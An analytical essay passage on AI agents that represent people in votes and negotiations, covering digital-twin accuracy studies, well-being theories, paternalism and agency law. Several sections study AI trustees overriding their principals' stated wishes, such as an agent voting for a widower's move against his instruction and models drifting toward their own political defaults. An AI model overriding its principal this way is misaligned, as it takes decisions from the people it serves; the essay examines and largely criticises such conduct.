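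Nobody believes the second row of the table. People often agree about when a friend is acting against her own goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because some are views about what counts as reasonable behaviour. An algorithm that started with a few of them might be able to learn the rest from data. So an agent can learn about values from behaviour, but only if somebody first supplies assumptions that the behaviour cannot justify.

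These assumptions are harmless when everyone shares them, but interpreting the investor's ballot requires one that people could dispute, about whether she votes with management out of trust or for lack of time. Common sense doesn't settle which. Even experts can disagree about what is rational. In the Allais paradox, for example, many people make a pair of choices between gambles that violates a standard axiom of decision theory. Armstrong and Mindermann note that when Slovic and Tversky studied it, participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

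The agent could ask the investor why she votes as she does. This is usually the best option, but her answer is also behaviour, and the agent can learn her values from it only by assuming that she is sincere and knows what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

### The case for behaviour

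These problems don't arise for an agent that only has to predict what the woman will take for lunch, because the theorem assumes that the observer can already do that. A designer can therefore avoid them by making behaviour the target. Two people who disagree about why the investor votes with management can still agree that she does, and they can check an agent's prediction against her next ballot. The designer doesn't have to decide how long the investor should reflect or which of her habits are mistakes, and so has fewer chances to replace her opinions with their own.

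Behavioural agents could also let people take part in many more decisions. In 2018 César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which software agents help citizens take part more often and in more detail. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* explains how this could "unbundle" politics. Parties offer bundles of policies partly because choosing one bundle takes less effort than judging hundreds of proposals. If an agent did that work, a citizen could support one party's tax policy and another's environmental policy.

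*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a hypothetical AI proxy that learns from a citizen's voting history and its conversations with her. It would need to ask her about a new ballot question only if her record didn't clearly indicate her position. It could also guess her answers to new or invented questions and check them with her, so that both could learn how reliable it was. Each citizen would decide how often her proxy contacted her. Schneier and Sanders stress that this depends on a lot of "ifs", including whether people could trust their proxies.

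But a person can have a clear record without having thought about her choices. The woman who always takes cake has a clear record, and so does the investor who has always voted with management without reading the papers. Schneier and Sanders's proxy could keep voting that way for the investor without asking her. It would consult her on subjects where she had wavered, which may be the ones she had thought about most. It would be better to consult her when the stakes are high or when she has never given a reason for her habit, even if the habit is easy to predict.

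Behaviour also has to be interpreted. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, consider a "behaviourist" reading of the term digital twin, which requires only that the model's output closely resemble what the person would say. They ask which version of the person the model should match, because people change and a trained model stays the same until somebody updates it. If the investor voted against management throughout her twenties and with management ever since, a model that weighted all her votes equally might predict that she would split her votes, which she has not done at any age. A designer can give recent votes more weight, but must then decide how much more, and whether a sudden change is a new habit or a one-year exception.

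### Reaching the same outcome

Jarrett and colleagues judge a representative by its effect on the group's outcome. To put their test precisely, let B be the behaviour of everyone in a group, and let B′ be the same except that the investor's agent acts in her place. A decision procedure τ turns behaviour into an outcome ω, and a payoff function Q scores that outcome for each participant. The agent represents her perfectly if

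E[Q(ω) | B, τ] = E[Q(ω) | B′, τ]

for every procedure τ and payoff function Q in some chosen classes. Here E is the expected value, which is needed because people and procedures can both be unpredictable. If the agent falls short, its score is the largest gap between the two sides for any τ and Q in those classes.

The procedures in the class determine how demanding this condition is. If the class contained only votes among a million shareholders with equal holdings, an agent that voted at random would nearly always pass, because one vote would hardly ever change the result. To detect such an agent, the class must include a procedure in which the person sometimes has the deciding vote. One such procedure is enough because Jarrett and colleagues use the largest gap across procedures, not the average.

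Jarrett and colleagues then tested whether language models could represent people in written discussions aimed at consensus. The data came from 1,662 discussions among British participants in groups of three to five. In each discussion, every participant wrote an opinion on a political question, a mediating AI drafted a statement for the group, every participant criticised the draft, and the AI revised it. They trained models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to write the criticisms, then tested them on people and questions excluded from the training data.

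In a discussion about a wealth tax, a participant supported some form of tax but worried that a severe one would drive wealthy people out of the country. The larger trained model's response was to agree with the draft but with a warning that the tax shouldn't be severe enough to make people leave. The smaller model's response contained only agreement with the draft and the comment that it captured the nuances well.

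When untrained models wrote the criticisms, the estimated payoffs from the final statement fell significantly. With trained models, the payoffs fell little or not at all, even when models replaced everyone in the group. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the models could read the person's own opinion on the question before writing her criticism. An agent voting on a new ballot would often have to predict that opinion. Jarrett and colleagues also used another model to estimate how much participants would agree with each statement, instead of asking them. They describe human endorsement as the most solid basis for judging a representative, and say they trained theirs for simulation, not to replace human accountability.

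The procedure also hid some of the errors. When models replaced only one person, the type of model made little difference to how closely the final statement resembled the original. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard unusual criticisms. So an agent could misrepresent a lone dissenter and still pass the test, because the mediator would have disregarded her anyway. The same agent might fail if the group later changed to a fairer procedure.

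### How well do digital twins predict individuals?

A digital twin's accuracy is easier to judge if we know how consistent the person is. People sometimes answer the same question differently two weeks apart, because they have changed their minds, misread it, or never had a firm view. If a woman repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks, a twin that matches 80% of her later answers predicts them about as well as her earlier answers did. Researchers therefore treat that 80%, her retest score, as a practical ceiling on the twin's accuracy.

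An agent could beat her retest score by learning her usual answer, so the score isn't a strict ceiling on the agent's accuracy. Suppose she says "yes" to a question 90% of the time, with random slips. Two of her answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but an agent that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. If she really changed her mind between the two surveys, however, no amount of data about her earlier views could guarantee that the agent would predict her new one.

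*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, first published in 2024, describes an early test on real policy proposals. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño and colleagues trained language models on the choices of half the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When left-wing volunteers chose Lula's proposals over others, it was 15 percentage points more accurate than a rule that always picked the ideologically closer candidate's proposal.

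For each volunteer in the test half, the models had a description that included age, sex, education, location and political ideology, but none of the volunteer's choices. Two people with the same description would get the same prediction even if they chose differently, so the models were not personal twins in the full sense. The models also predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and graduates more accurately than non-graduates.

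Later studies gave the models far more information about each person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also collected their survey answers and choices in economic games. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reported that the agents in an earlier version of the study matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and adds more comparisons. These make the 85% less impressive, because predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone would score about 75% on the same scale.

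Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They built digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share an article or apply for a job. The table compares the two sets of results. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on 150 survey questions, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so the two accuracy columns are not on the same scale.

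| What the prediction used | Park and colleagues: exact matches | Peng and colleagues: accuracy | Peng and colleagues: correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the individual | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 (model alone) | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Detailed personal data | 72.8% (interview and survey) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
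| The person's own answers, two weeks later | 79.5% | not measured | not measured |

In Park's study, the detailed data raised accuracy about two thirds of the way from the level achieved by guessing the most common answer to the retest score. In Peng's study, nearly all of the improvement over random guessing came from the language model alone, and the detailed twins were not significantly more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts. The correlations improved, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

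The difference probably comes partly from the questions. Park and colleagues asked mostly about general attitudes to subjects such as politics, religion and family, and a long interview about someone's life is likely to cover most of these. They removed questions that overlapped too much with the interview, but a person's views on politics may still follow from what she says about her family. Peng and colleagues deliberately used unfamiliar studies. An AI representative would face both kinds of question. A ballot question on abortion might resemble those in Park's survey, but a question about a company's emissions reporting is probably closer to those in Peng's new studies.

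Peng's correlation is also the more useful measure for a vote. For each question, it shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers too. A model can have high average accuracy just by predicting the most common answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes from personality questionnaires that low average error is not enough to show that a model has captured an individual, because many models stay close to the population's typical answers. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits.

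Park's economic games are especially relevant to behavioural representation because participants had real money at stake. Interviews and surveys did not reduce the average error in these games, which was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the combined data. People's own retest error was 0.21. An agent that can predict a person's survey answers may therefore still fail to predict her behaviour. The simulations also chose the option that would earn the most money more often than people did, and Peng and colleagues found a similar "hyper-rationality" in their twins. An agent that bargained for a generous person might therefore take more than she would.

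Giving an agent more of a person's record can also make it less like her. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) built agents from the accounts of 1,186 X users who had posted about the 2024 American election. Each agent replied to a post that its user had answered. When the model DeepSeek was given only the fact that a user leaned Republican, about 45% of its replies leaned Republican. This rose to 95% when it was given her profile and a sample of her posts. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

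Nudo and colleagues call this generative exaggeration. The agents with more information also used more partisan hashtags, emojis and abusive language, and they caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. The experiment measured the slant and tone of replies, so it does not show that the agents would have voted differently from their users. But an AI representative also has to deliberate and negotiate, and an agent that argued like a partisan would represent a moderate citizen badly even if it voted as the citizen wanted.

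In a large vote, agents' errors about individuals may cancel out. Suppose 52% of shareholders support a proposal, and agents mistake a quarter of supporters for opponents and a quarter of opponents for supporters. The agents will record 51% in favour, so the proposal still passes, although a quarter of shareholders have had votes cast against their wishes. Suppose instead that 45% support it, and the agents mistake 20% of supporters for opponents and 30% of opponents for supporters. They are again wrong about roughly a quarter of shareholders, but they record 52.5% in favour, so the proposal passes even though most shareholders oppose it.

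There is evidence that some errors lean in one political direction. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group that worked on Peng's study, reports a "blue shift", in which richer descriptions of people made the simulated results more progressive. A company that wanted its agents to vote on people's behalf would therefore have to measure errors separately for each political group, because a good average score could hide a bias large enough to change the result of a vote.

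### When people do things they do not endorse

An agent that copied a person's behaviour perfectly would also copy things she wishes she didn't do. Some of the best evidence for this comes from websites that learn from what users click. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a user whose scrolling depends on two processes, an impulsive one that responds to temptation and a slower one that judges whether the time is well spent. She may keep scrolling because she values what she sees, or because temptation keeps overriding her better judgement. A platform that only measures time on the site can't distinguish these cases, and changes that make her stay longer can leave her worse off.

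This is a mathematical version of the dieter in the cafeteria. Kleinberg and colleagues can infer the user's real interests because they assume that the impulsive process causes her errors. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable. The assumption is plausible for late-night scrolling, but less so for someone who follows her conscience on impulse and later talks herself out of it.

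In *Targeting recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Poruz Khambatta and colleagues tested directly for a gap between behaviour and preference. In an experiment with more than 6,000 participants, they compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they wished they wanted. The second kind got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and thought their time had been better spent. An agent judged by how well it predicted clicks would therefore have scored worse for making the second kind of recommendation.

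Smitha Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), compared the posts Twitter's algorithm picked for users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm, which ranked posts by predicted engagement, amplified angry political posts and hostility towards the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced hostility but had a possible drawback, as there was some sign that users would see more from their own side.

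Chatbots may create the same gap. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied how Americans judge slanted answers to political questions. Hall reports in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that Democrats preferred more left-wing answers and Republicans more right-wing ones, but both groups liked neutral answers best. He also cites research in which people preferred talking to chatbots that shared their politics, even though those chatbots left them less informed. Hall suggests that users may be torn between a considered wish for neutrality and the pleasure of hearing what they want to hear. This is reasonable, but people can rate an answer as quickly as they choose a chatbot, so the ratings may not reflect more thought than the choices.

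Khambatta, Milli and Hall all rely on what people say when asked, so their findings are evidence of a gap between behaviour and expressed preference. None of them measured people's judgements after an afternoon of reflection. The findings still count against treating behaviour as a substitute for reflective judgement. If someone's clicks differ from what she says she wants after a moment's thought, we have little reason to expect them to match what she would want after much more thought.

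Some behaviour does bear on what a person would endorse. People set limits on their own screen time, delete apps, and ask a friend to move the cake out of reach. An agent could treat these actions as evidence that they consider their usual behaviour a mistake. If the investor once signed up for reminders to read each company's papers and then ignored them all, the sign-up may be better evidence of how she wants to vote than her votes are. But the agent would still have to assume that she was thinking more clearly when she asked for the reminders than when she ignored them. She may have ignored them because she read the first few and decided they were a waste of time.

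## When may an agent serve a person's interests rather than their wishes?

An agent that served the investor's interests would need to know what was good for her, but not why she ignored her reminders. People already hire doctors and accountants partly for knowledge they don't have themselves. But a patient can refuse treatment, whereas an agent that serves a person's interests might act even if she refuses.

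Suppose a housing cooperative is voting on whether to sell its old building, which has no lift, and move everyone to a new one with a lift and a nurse on call. One resident, an 82-year-old widower, has fallen twice on the stairs. He has told his AI representative to vote against the move because he wants to stay in the flat where he lived with his wife. The agent estimates that moving would be better for him.

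### What counts as an interest

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of what is good for a person into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. According to hedonism, a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If the widower would fall less often in the new building and enjoy the company there, a hedonist agent votes for the move. Robert Nozick objected that people would refuse to spend their lives plugged into a machine that gave them wonderful but false experiences, because they want to do things and not merely seem to do them. His objection also applies, on a smaller scale, to the widower. If he would be happier falsely believing that the council had condemned his old building, hedonism gives the agent a reason to let him believe it.

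On a desire theory, a person is better off when she gets what she wants, so believing that she has it is not enough. But adding up satisfied desires gives odd results. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning. Someone with a free and endless supply could satisfy that craving every day, but it would be strange to say that taking up the drug had improved her life. One repair gives priority to desires about life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. Another counts what a person would want if she were informed. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan, raised in a monastery, who turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what those lives are like. The widower has never lived in a building with a lift and a nurse, so his wish to stay may be similarly uninformed.

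On an objective list theory, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Critics call this elitist. The theory is also hard for the widower's agent to apply. Health and friendship count in favour of the move, but autonomy, which some of these theorists put on the list, counts against moving him when he has said no. The agent would need to know how much weight to give each good, which the theory doesn't specify.

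No theory of well-being gives anyone permission to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people and still oppose all interference with how they live. So the agent could be right about the widower's interests and still be wrong to vote for the move.

### When interests and endorsement coincide

On the informed-desire theory, an interest agent has to work out what the widower would want if he knew all the facts. A dispositional agent whose R is full information has to work out nearly the same thing.

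How far they merge depends on whether a desire theory counts only the desires people actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it must. The monk would want to be a gardener if he knew what gardening was like, but he doesn't want it now, so on this version giving him the job now would not benefit him. His case therefore shows less than it seemed to. An interest agent that followed this rule could disregard desires based on ignorance but, unlike a dispositional agent, could not act on desires the person had yet to form. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, describes subjective theories more loosely, as holding that something is good for a person only if she has a favourable attitude towards it or would have one under idealised conditions. On that description, the two agents differ much less.

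On either version, what people endorse can still differ from what is good for them, as it does if the investor supports the emissions report at her own expense.

Objective list theories can also give weight to what a person endorses. On hybrid versions, friendship benefits a person only if she also wants or enjoys it. If the list includes autonomy, an agent that overrules the widower harms him in one respect even if it helps him in others. So the interest target is clearly separate from the dispositional target only if the developer adopts hedonism or a strict objective list. Under those theories, an agent is also most likely to act against what its principal would accept.

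### Burke at Bristol

The classic argument for letting representatives use their own judgement comes from Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which he gave in 1774, just after winning the election. Another candidate had said that a member's will should be subservient to the voters'. Burke replied that this would be right if government were a matter of will, but that it is a matter of reason and judgement. He asked what sort of reason it could be if "the determination precedes the discussion" and the people who decide may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

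This is a good argument against giving an AI representative rigid instructions. Suppose that during the cooperative's negotiations another resident's agent offers the widower first choice of flats in the new building, including one that overlooks his old street. If his agent can only vote no, it can't accept an offer he might have wanted. But distance is no longer a reason for the agent to decide alone, because it can send him a message. Burke's argument now applies mainly when the principal can't answer in time, or when there are so many questions that answering them would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

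The rest of the speech gives less support to interest representation. Burke said that Parliament was not "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests", and that a member should oppose his own constituents' interest if it conflicted with the good of the whole community. An assembly of interest agents, each trying to get the most for its own principal, would closely resemble the congress he rejected. Burke also thought that a representative should stay in very close contact with his constituents and give great weight to their wishes. The voters could also get rid of him, and in 1780 he withdrew from the contest at Bristol when it became clear that he would lose.

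Hanna Pitkin makes a better case for representing interests. She argues that a representative must act in the principal's interest, but that "the way he does it must be responsive to the principal's wishes" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The representative doesn't have to carry out those wishes, but Pitkin assumes that the principal is capable of judgement and does not object to what the representative does in his name. If the widower had said nothing about the move, his agent could vote for it under this formula. Since he has objected, the agent owes him at least an explanation. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge describes a suitable process, deliberative accountability, in which principal and representative question each other to find out whether they still agree and why.

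Pitkin allowed a representative to remain at odds with constituents who had mistaken their own interests, if there was a good explanation of how they had gone wrong. So the agent's explanation matters a great deal, and its quality depends on whether the agent's view of the widower's interests is really about him.

### Models voting as trustees

*From Delegates to Trustees*, the experiment with a hundred invented American voters, provides the most direct evidence on this question. Fulay and colleagues had delegate models predict each voter's choice, while trustee models scored a "yes" and a "no" from 0 to 100 for how good each would be for the voter.

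They combined the scores in two ways. In the simpler method, the model gives each option a short-term score S and a long-term score L. The researchers choose a weight w between 0 and 1 for the short term, and the total is

U = wS + (1 − w)L

One of the invented voters is Maria, a Republican manager who lives with and cares for her elderly parents. On universal healthcare, Claude, Anthropic's model, scored a "yes" at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a "no" at 75 and 50. If the short-term weight w is 0.4, "yes" gets 64 and "no" gets 60, so the trustee votes for universal healthcare. If w is 0.6, "yes" gets 61 and "no" gets 65, so it votes against. The two options tie when w is 0.5.

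The other method divides the next thirty years into six five-year periods. The model scores each option in each period, and the researchers multiply each successive period's score by another factor of δ:

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + δ⁴u₄ + δ⁵u₅

If δ is 1, all periods count equally. If it is 0.5, the last period counts 1/32 as much as the first.

In both methods, whoever sets the weight can decide the vote. Nobody can determine the right weight from Maria's profile, and caring more about the near future isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone whose parents are frail now may have good reason to care most about the next few years.

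The study covered ten contested policies, including the minimum wage, abortion, immigration and prison sentences, and five on which experts largely agree: cutting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water, and vaccination for schoolchildren. The models voted on two opposite wordings of each policy. Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without giving it a voter to represent, and they call this view the model's default.

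On policies where experts agree, trustees that gave most weight to the long term usually moved towards the experts' view. The models cast 75% of their votes for restricting carbon emissions as delegates and nearly 100% as trustees. On the contested policies, the trustees moved towards the models' own defaults. Agreement with the default rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet.

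Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better decisions on settled questions and more bias on contested ones. But both results could arise because the trustee drifts towards the model's default answers. On the settled questions, 39 of the 40 default answers they list match the experts' view, so a trustee that drifted this way would appear to be learning from the experts. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need questions on which the experts agree and the model's default is wrong.

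### What the drift means

Drift doesn't prove that the trustees were wrong about anyone's interests, because universal healthcare may benefit nearly everyone, in which case a good trustee would often vote for it. But an estimate of someone's interests is worth acting on only if different interests would have led to a different estimate. Three of the four models judged universal healthcare better in the long run for practically all of the hundred voters, although six of them earned more than $200,000 a year and would presumably pay much of the cost. These three models seem to have judged whether the policy is good for the country, rather than whether it is good for each voter.

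Some of the smaller models cast contradictory votes that no set of interests could explain. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted for higher tariffs 97% of the time and for low tariffs every time. Claude Haiku always voted to allow genetically modified food when asked about allowing it, but voted to ban it 86% of the time when asked about a ban. Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini was not capable enough to give reliable scores.

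The drift also affects some people far more than others. The table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched the model's default.

| Voters | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Agreement fell among Democrats, so some information about individuals must have affected the trustees' scores, which were not just their defaults. But a Republican had far more to lose by letting a model decide what was good for her. If millions of people used the same model as a trustee, its default would influence all their votes at once. Fulay and colleagues warn that this could give a lot of power to the company that provides the model.

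Another invented voter, Margaret, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. When acting as her trustee, it voted for the pension, which scored higher in both the short and the long term, so no weighting of the two could change the result. Its reasoning covered her health and her money but did not mention her belief in self-reliance. That belief may not be part of her interests, though on a desire theory it might well be.

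Margaret is not a real person, so the study can't show whether the delegates predicted real votes or whether the trustees would have made anyone's life better. The models it tested are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But the gap between delegate and trustee was bigger in the study's larger models than in its smaller ones, so greater capability alone may not remove the drift.

### The charge of paternalism

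Even if all these problems were solved and the widower's agent was right that moving would be better for him, voting for the move might still be paternalistic. In his 1971 essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defined paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that refer only to that person's own welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also called *Paternalism*, gives three conditions: one person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because he believes it will benefit her or promote her interests or values.

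The interference condition is the hardest to apply. Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's judgement about money, so he leaves that child's share of the inheritance to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. This might not interfere with anyone's liberty, since the child had no right to the money. The widower's case is different because the vote belongs to him, and he has said how he wants to use it.

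Other philosophers think the main wrong of paternalism is disrespect. Cholbi (2016) discusses two of them in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*. Seana Shiffrin argues that a paternalist substitutes his judgement for another person's on matters that are properly hers to decide, which intrudes on her agency and insults it. Jonathan Quong emphasises the paternalist's negative judgement of her abilities. The paternalist can make this judgement without thinking his own abilities are better. A man might hide his friend's cigarettes because he thinks the friend has no willpower, even though he knows he has none himself.

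These accounts explain why it matters if an agent casts a ballot against its principal's wishes, even though one ballot rarely changes the result. If the cooperative votes to stay anyway, the widower keeps his flat, but his agent has still treated him as unfit to make the decision.

This charge can apply even if the software has no opinion of him, because people decide how the software behaves. A developer who designs agents to overrule their users because users make bad choices has made the negative judgement that Quong describes about all of them, without having met any of them. Cholbi also allows that paternalism can be unintentional, so the developer can be paternalistic without noticing.

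Dispositional agents can also be charged with paternalism. Suppose an agent votes for the move because it predicts that, after a week in the new building, the widower would endorse having moved. The agent has used his vote against his instructions, without his consent, to promote his values, so it meets all three of Dworkin's conditions. Overriding him is less insulting if the agent relies on his judgement rather than its own, but here it has only its own prediction of his judgement.

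### Correcting means and replacing ends

Interfering with how a person pursues her goals seems less serious than giving her new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first weak paternalism and the second strong paternalism. A weak paternalist would stop a person from jumping out of a window if she expects to float to the ground. A strong paternalist would also stop her if she wants to jump because she thinks spontaneity is important.

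Suppose the widower opposes the move only because he loves gardening and thinks the new building has no garden. If it does have one, voting against the move would defeat his aim. But if he opposes it because he wants to live where his wife lived, no fact about the new building shows that he is mistaken, and an agent that votes for the move replaces his aim with another.

Even in the garden case, the agent should tell him about the garden before doing anything else. Dworkin argues that a society must use the least restrictive way of protecting people, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. For an AI representative, that usually means sending a message. John Stuart Mill thought that if there was no time to warn a man about to step onto a damaged bridge, it was right to seize him to find out whether he knew the danger. An agent will seldom be that short of time, because ballots usually stay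 open for days.

Some mistakes fall between these cases. Dworkin imagines a driver who knows how likely injury is and still thinks that fastening a seat belt is too much trouble. Dworkin himself agrees that the belt is worth fastening but doesn't fasten it. He thinks the case for interference is stronger when people neglect their own preferences, as he does, but he also suspects that the driver is irrational, because after a serious crash the driver would admit that the belt hadn't been so inconvenient.

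This appeal to hindsight is weak because it judges the decision only by how he would see it if it turned out badly. Suppose the widower has a one in ten chance of a bad fall if he stays. If he breaks his hip, he may well say that he should have moved. But he is much more likely to avoid a bad fall, and then he may be glad he stayed.

Cass Sunstein applies a similar test to "nudges", which he and Richard Thaler defend. Nudges are ways of presenting options that steer people without taking any option away, such as putting the healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. A nudge passes Sunstein's test if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". This rules out replacing a person's ends with someone else's, and an interest agent that followed the test would have to take account of what its principal thinks.

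But the result of the test depends on when people judge. The widower thinks today that he would be worse off in the new building. If he moves, he may make friends and be glad of it within a year, but he may be just as glad if he stays. In that case, his agent would pass the test whichever way it voted. His verdict is more useful if he gives it before the vote, after seeing the new building and learning about his risk of falling, but then the agent is asking what he would endorse on reflection.

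Nudges also leave the choice open. A diner can still take the cake placed behind the salad, but the widower can't change his ballot after voting closes. An agent could nudge him by drafting a vote for the move, explaining it, and letting him change it with one tap. That would be much easier to defend than casting the vote without telling him, though he might defer to the draft too readily.

### Consent in advance

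Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore any later order to release him, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. Dworkin thinks the crew were entitled to refuse when he asked to be set free, even if he claimed to have changed his mind, since a change of mind was what he wanted to guard against. Cholbi likewise argues that such interference is not paternalism if the person has consented to it.

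Consent can therefore remove the charge, but only for what the person consented to. Odysseus named the danger, the remedy and the order his crew should ignore, and the arrangement lasted only until they had passed the Sirens. But an investor who ticks a box that says "act in my best interests" hasn't said whether her interests are her pleasures, her desires or her savings, or how much the next year should count compared with the next thirty. Her consent would mean much more if she said, "Vote for whatever protects my pension, even if I complain about lower dividends this year."

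Dworkin compares general consent of this kind to an insurance policy. People know they are sometimes ignorant or weak-willed, so they might reasonably let a government protect them in certain ways. He admits that this is close to a blank cheque and so needs careful limits. The case for protection is strongest when a decision is dangerous and hard to reverse, or when someone makes it under great pressure. Even for suicide, he thinks rational people would accept an enforced waiting period but not an absolute ban. He also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere. On this view, an agent would have little reason to overrule someone on a routine shareholder vote, because the vote does not endanger her and she can often revisit it the following year.

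Odysseus's arrangement also conflicts with the idea that people can take back the authority they give an agent. If the investor can cancel her instruction whenever she likes, it can't protect her from a moment of panic, but if she can't cancel it, the agent may go on enforcing a plan she has abandoned for good reasons. A delay is a sensible compromise. She could have any change take effect after a week, with no votes cast in the meantime, and keep the power to dismiss the agent at once.

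### The duty of loyalty

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the law of agency to AI agents. It quotes a standard American statement of that law, which defines agency as a "fiduciary relationship" in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. A fiduciary has a duty of loyalty and so must act for the benefit of the principal, the person they represent, and not for their own or a third party's.

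A duty of loyalty forbids an agent to act for certain reasons. If a fund manager supplies the investor's AI representative and also earns fees from the company opposing the emissions report, the agent must not vote with the company to protect those fees. The duty gives less guidance when the agent is trying only to benefit the investor. Two loyal agents could vote differently if one gave priority to her savings and the other to her friendships.

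A legal agent acts subject to the principal's control, so the duty to benefit her doesn't give the agent general permission to ignore her instructions. An accountant who thinks a client should save more can say so, but can't move the client's money into a pension after the client has refused. Burke, by contrast, claimed that a representative had the right to vote against his constituents' instructions.

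Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online shopping platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should report back, or whether it can delegate to other agents. Agency law has principles for filling such gaps, but Kolt argues that the usual ways of enforcing good behaviour may not work on AI agents, which act very fast and make decisions that people can't easily interpret. Software also can't agree to be loyal in the way the legal definition requires, so in practice the duty of loyalty would have to fall on the companies that build or supply the software.

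Another limit is that a rule against conflicts of interest may not cover the drift in the trustee experiments. If an agent votes for more immigration because its underlying model is biased that way, nobody has taken a bribe or profited from the vote. A claim based on the duty of care, which concerns competence, would have more chance of success. A developer would be careless, even if loyal, if it sold agents knowing that they tended to treat the model's political bias as a guide to the user's welfare.

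### Principals who cannot form a view

Some principals have no considered wishes to override. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a playground or a car park, and an AI agent represents its four-year-olds. A behavioural agent might ask for whatever they reached for first. A dispositional agent would have to predict what a four-year-old would endorse after careful reflection, but she would have to be much older to reflect carefully, and what she endorsed then would also depend on how her parents had raised her. Her interests are easier to identify, because all the main theories of well-being imply that she needs safety, play and friends.

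Acting for a child's good without her consent is not objectionable in the way it is with a competent adult. Mill put the burden of proof on anyone who opposed paternalism towards a child. But Dworkin sets a limit by describing parental paternalism as a bet that the child will later recognise that the parent was right. An agent for young children should therefore be wary of choices that would make sense to them later only if they grew up to share the agent's opinions. Children also become competent gradually. A fourteen-year-old may have a sound view about a playground, and her agent should ask for it.

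Adults who have lost the ability to decide are a different case, because they once had views of their own. Medicine has a best-interests standard for patients whose wishes nobody can discover.

Animals will never be able to say whether an agent judged their interests correctly. An agent representing hens in a debate about cage sizes could not rely on what a fully informed hen would want, because it is hard to make sense of that idea. Hedonism is easier to apply, and so is a theory on which it is good for a hen to do what hens naturally do. Behaviour is useful here as evidence of interests. If a hen will push open a heavy door to reach a nest, the nest probably matters to her. The agent's developer would also have to decide whether a single theory of well-being covers every creature whose life can go well or badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers think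 one does, but that some would have separate theories for humans and other animals, or for adults and children.

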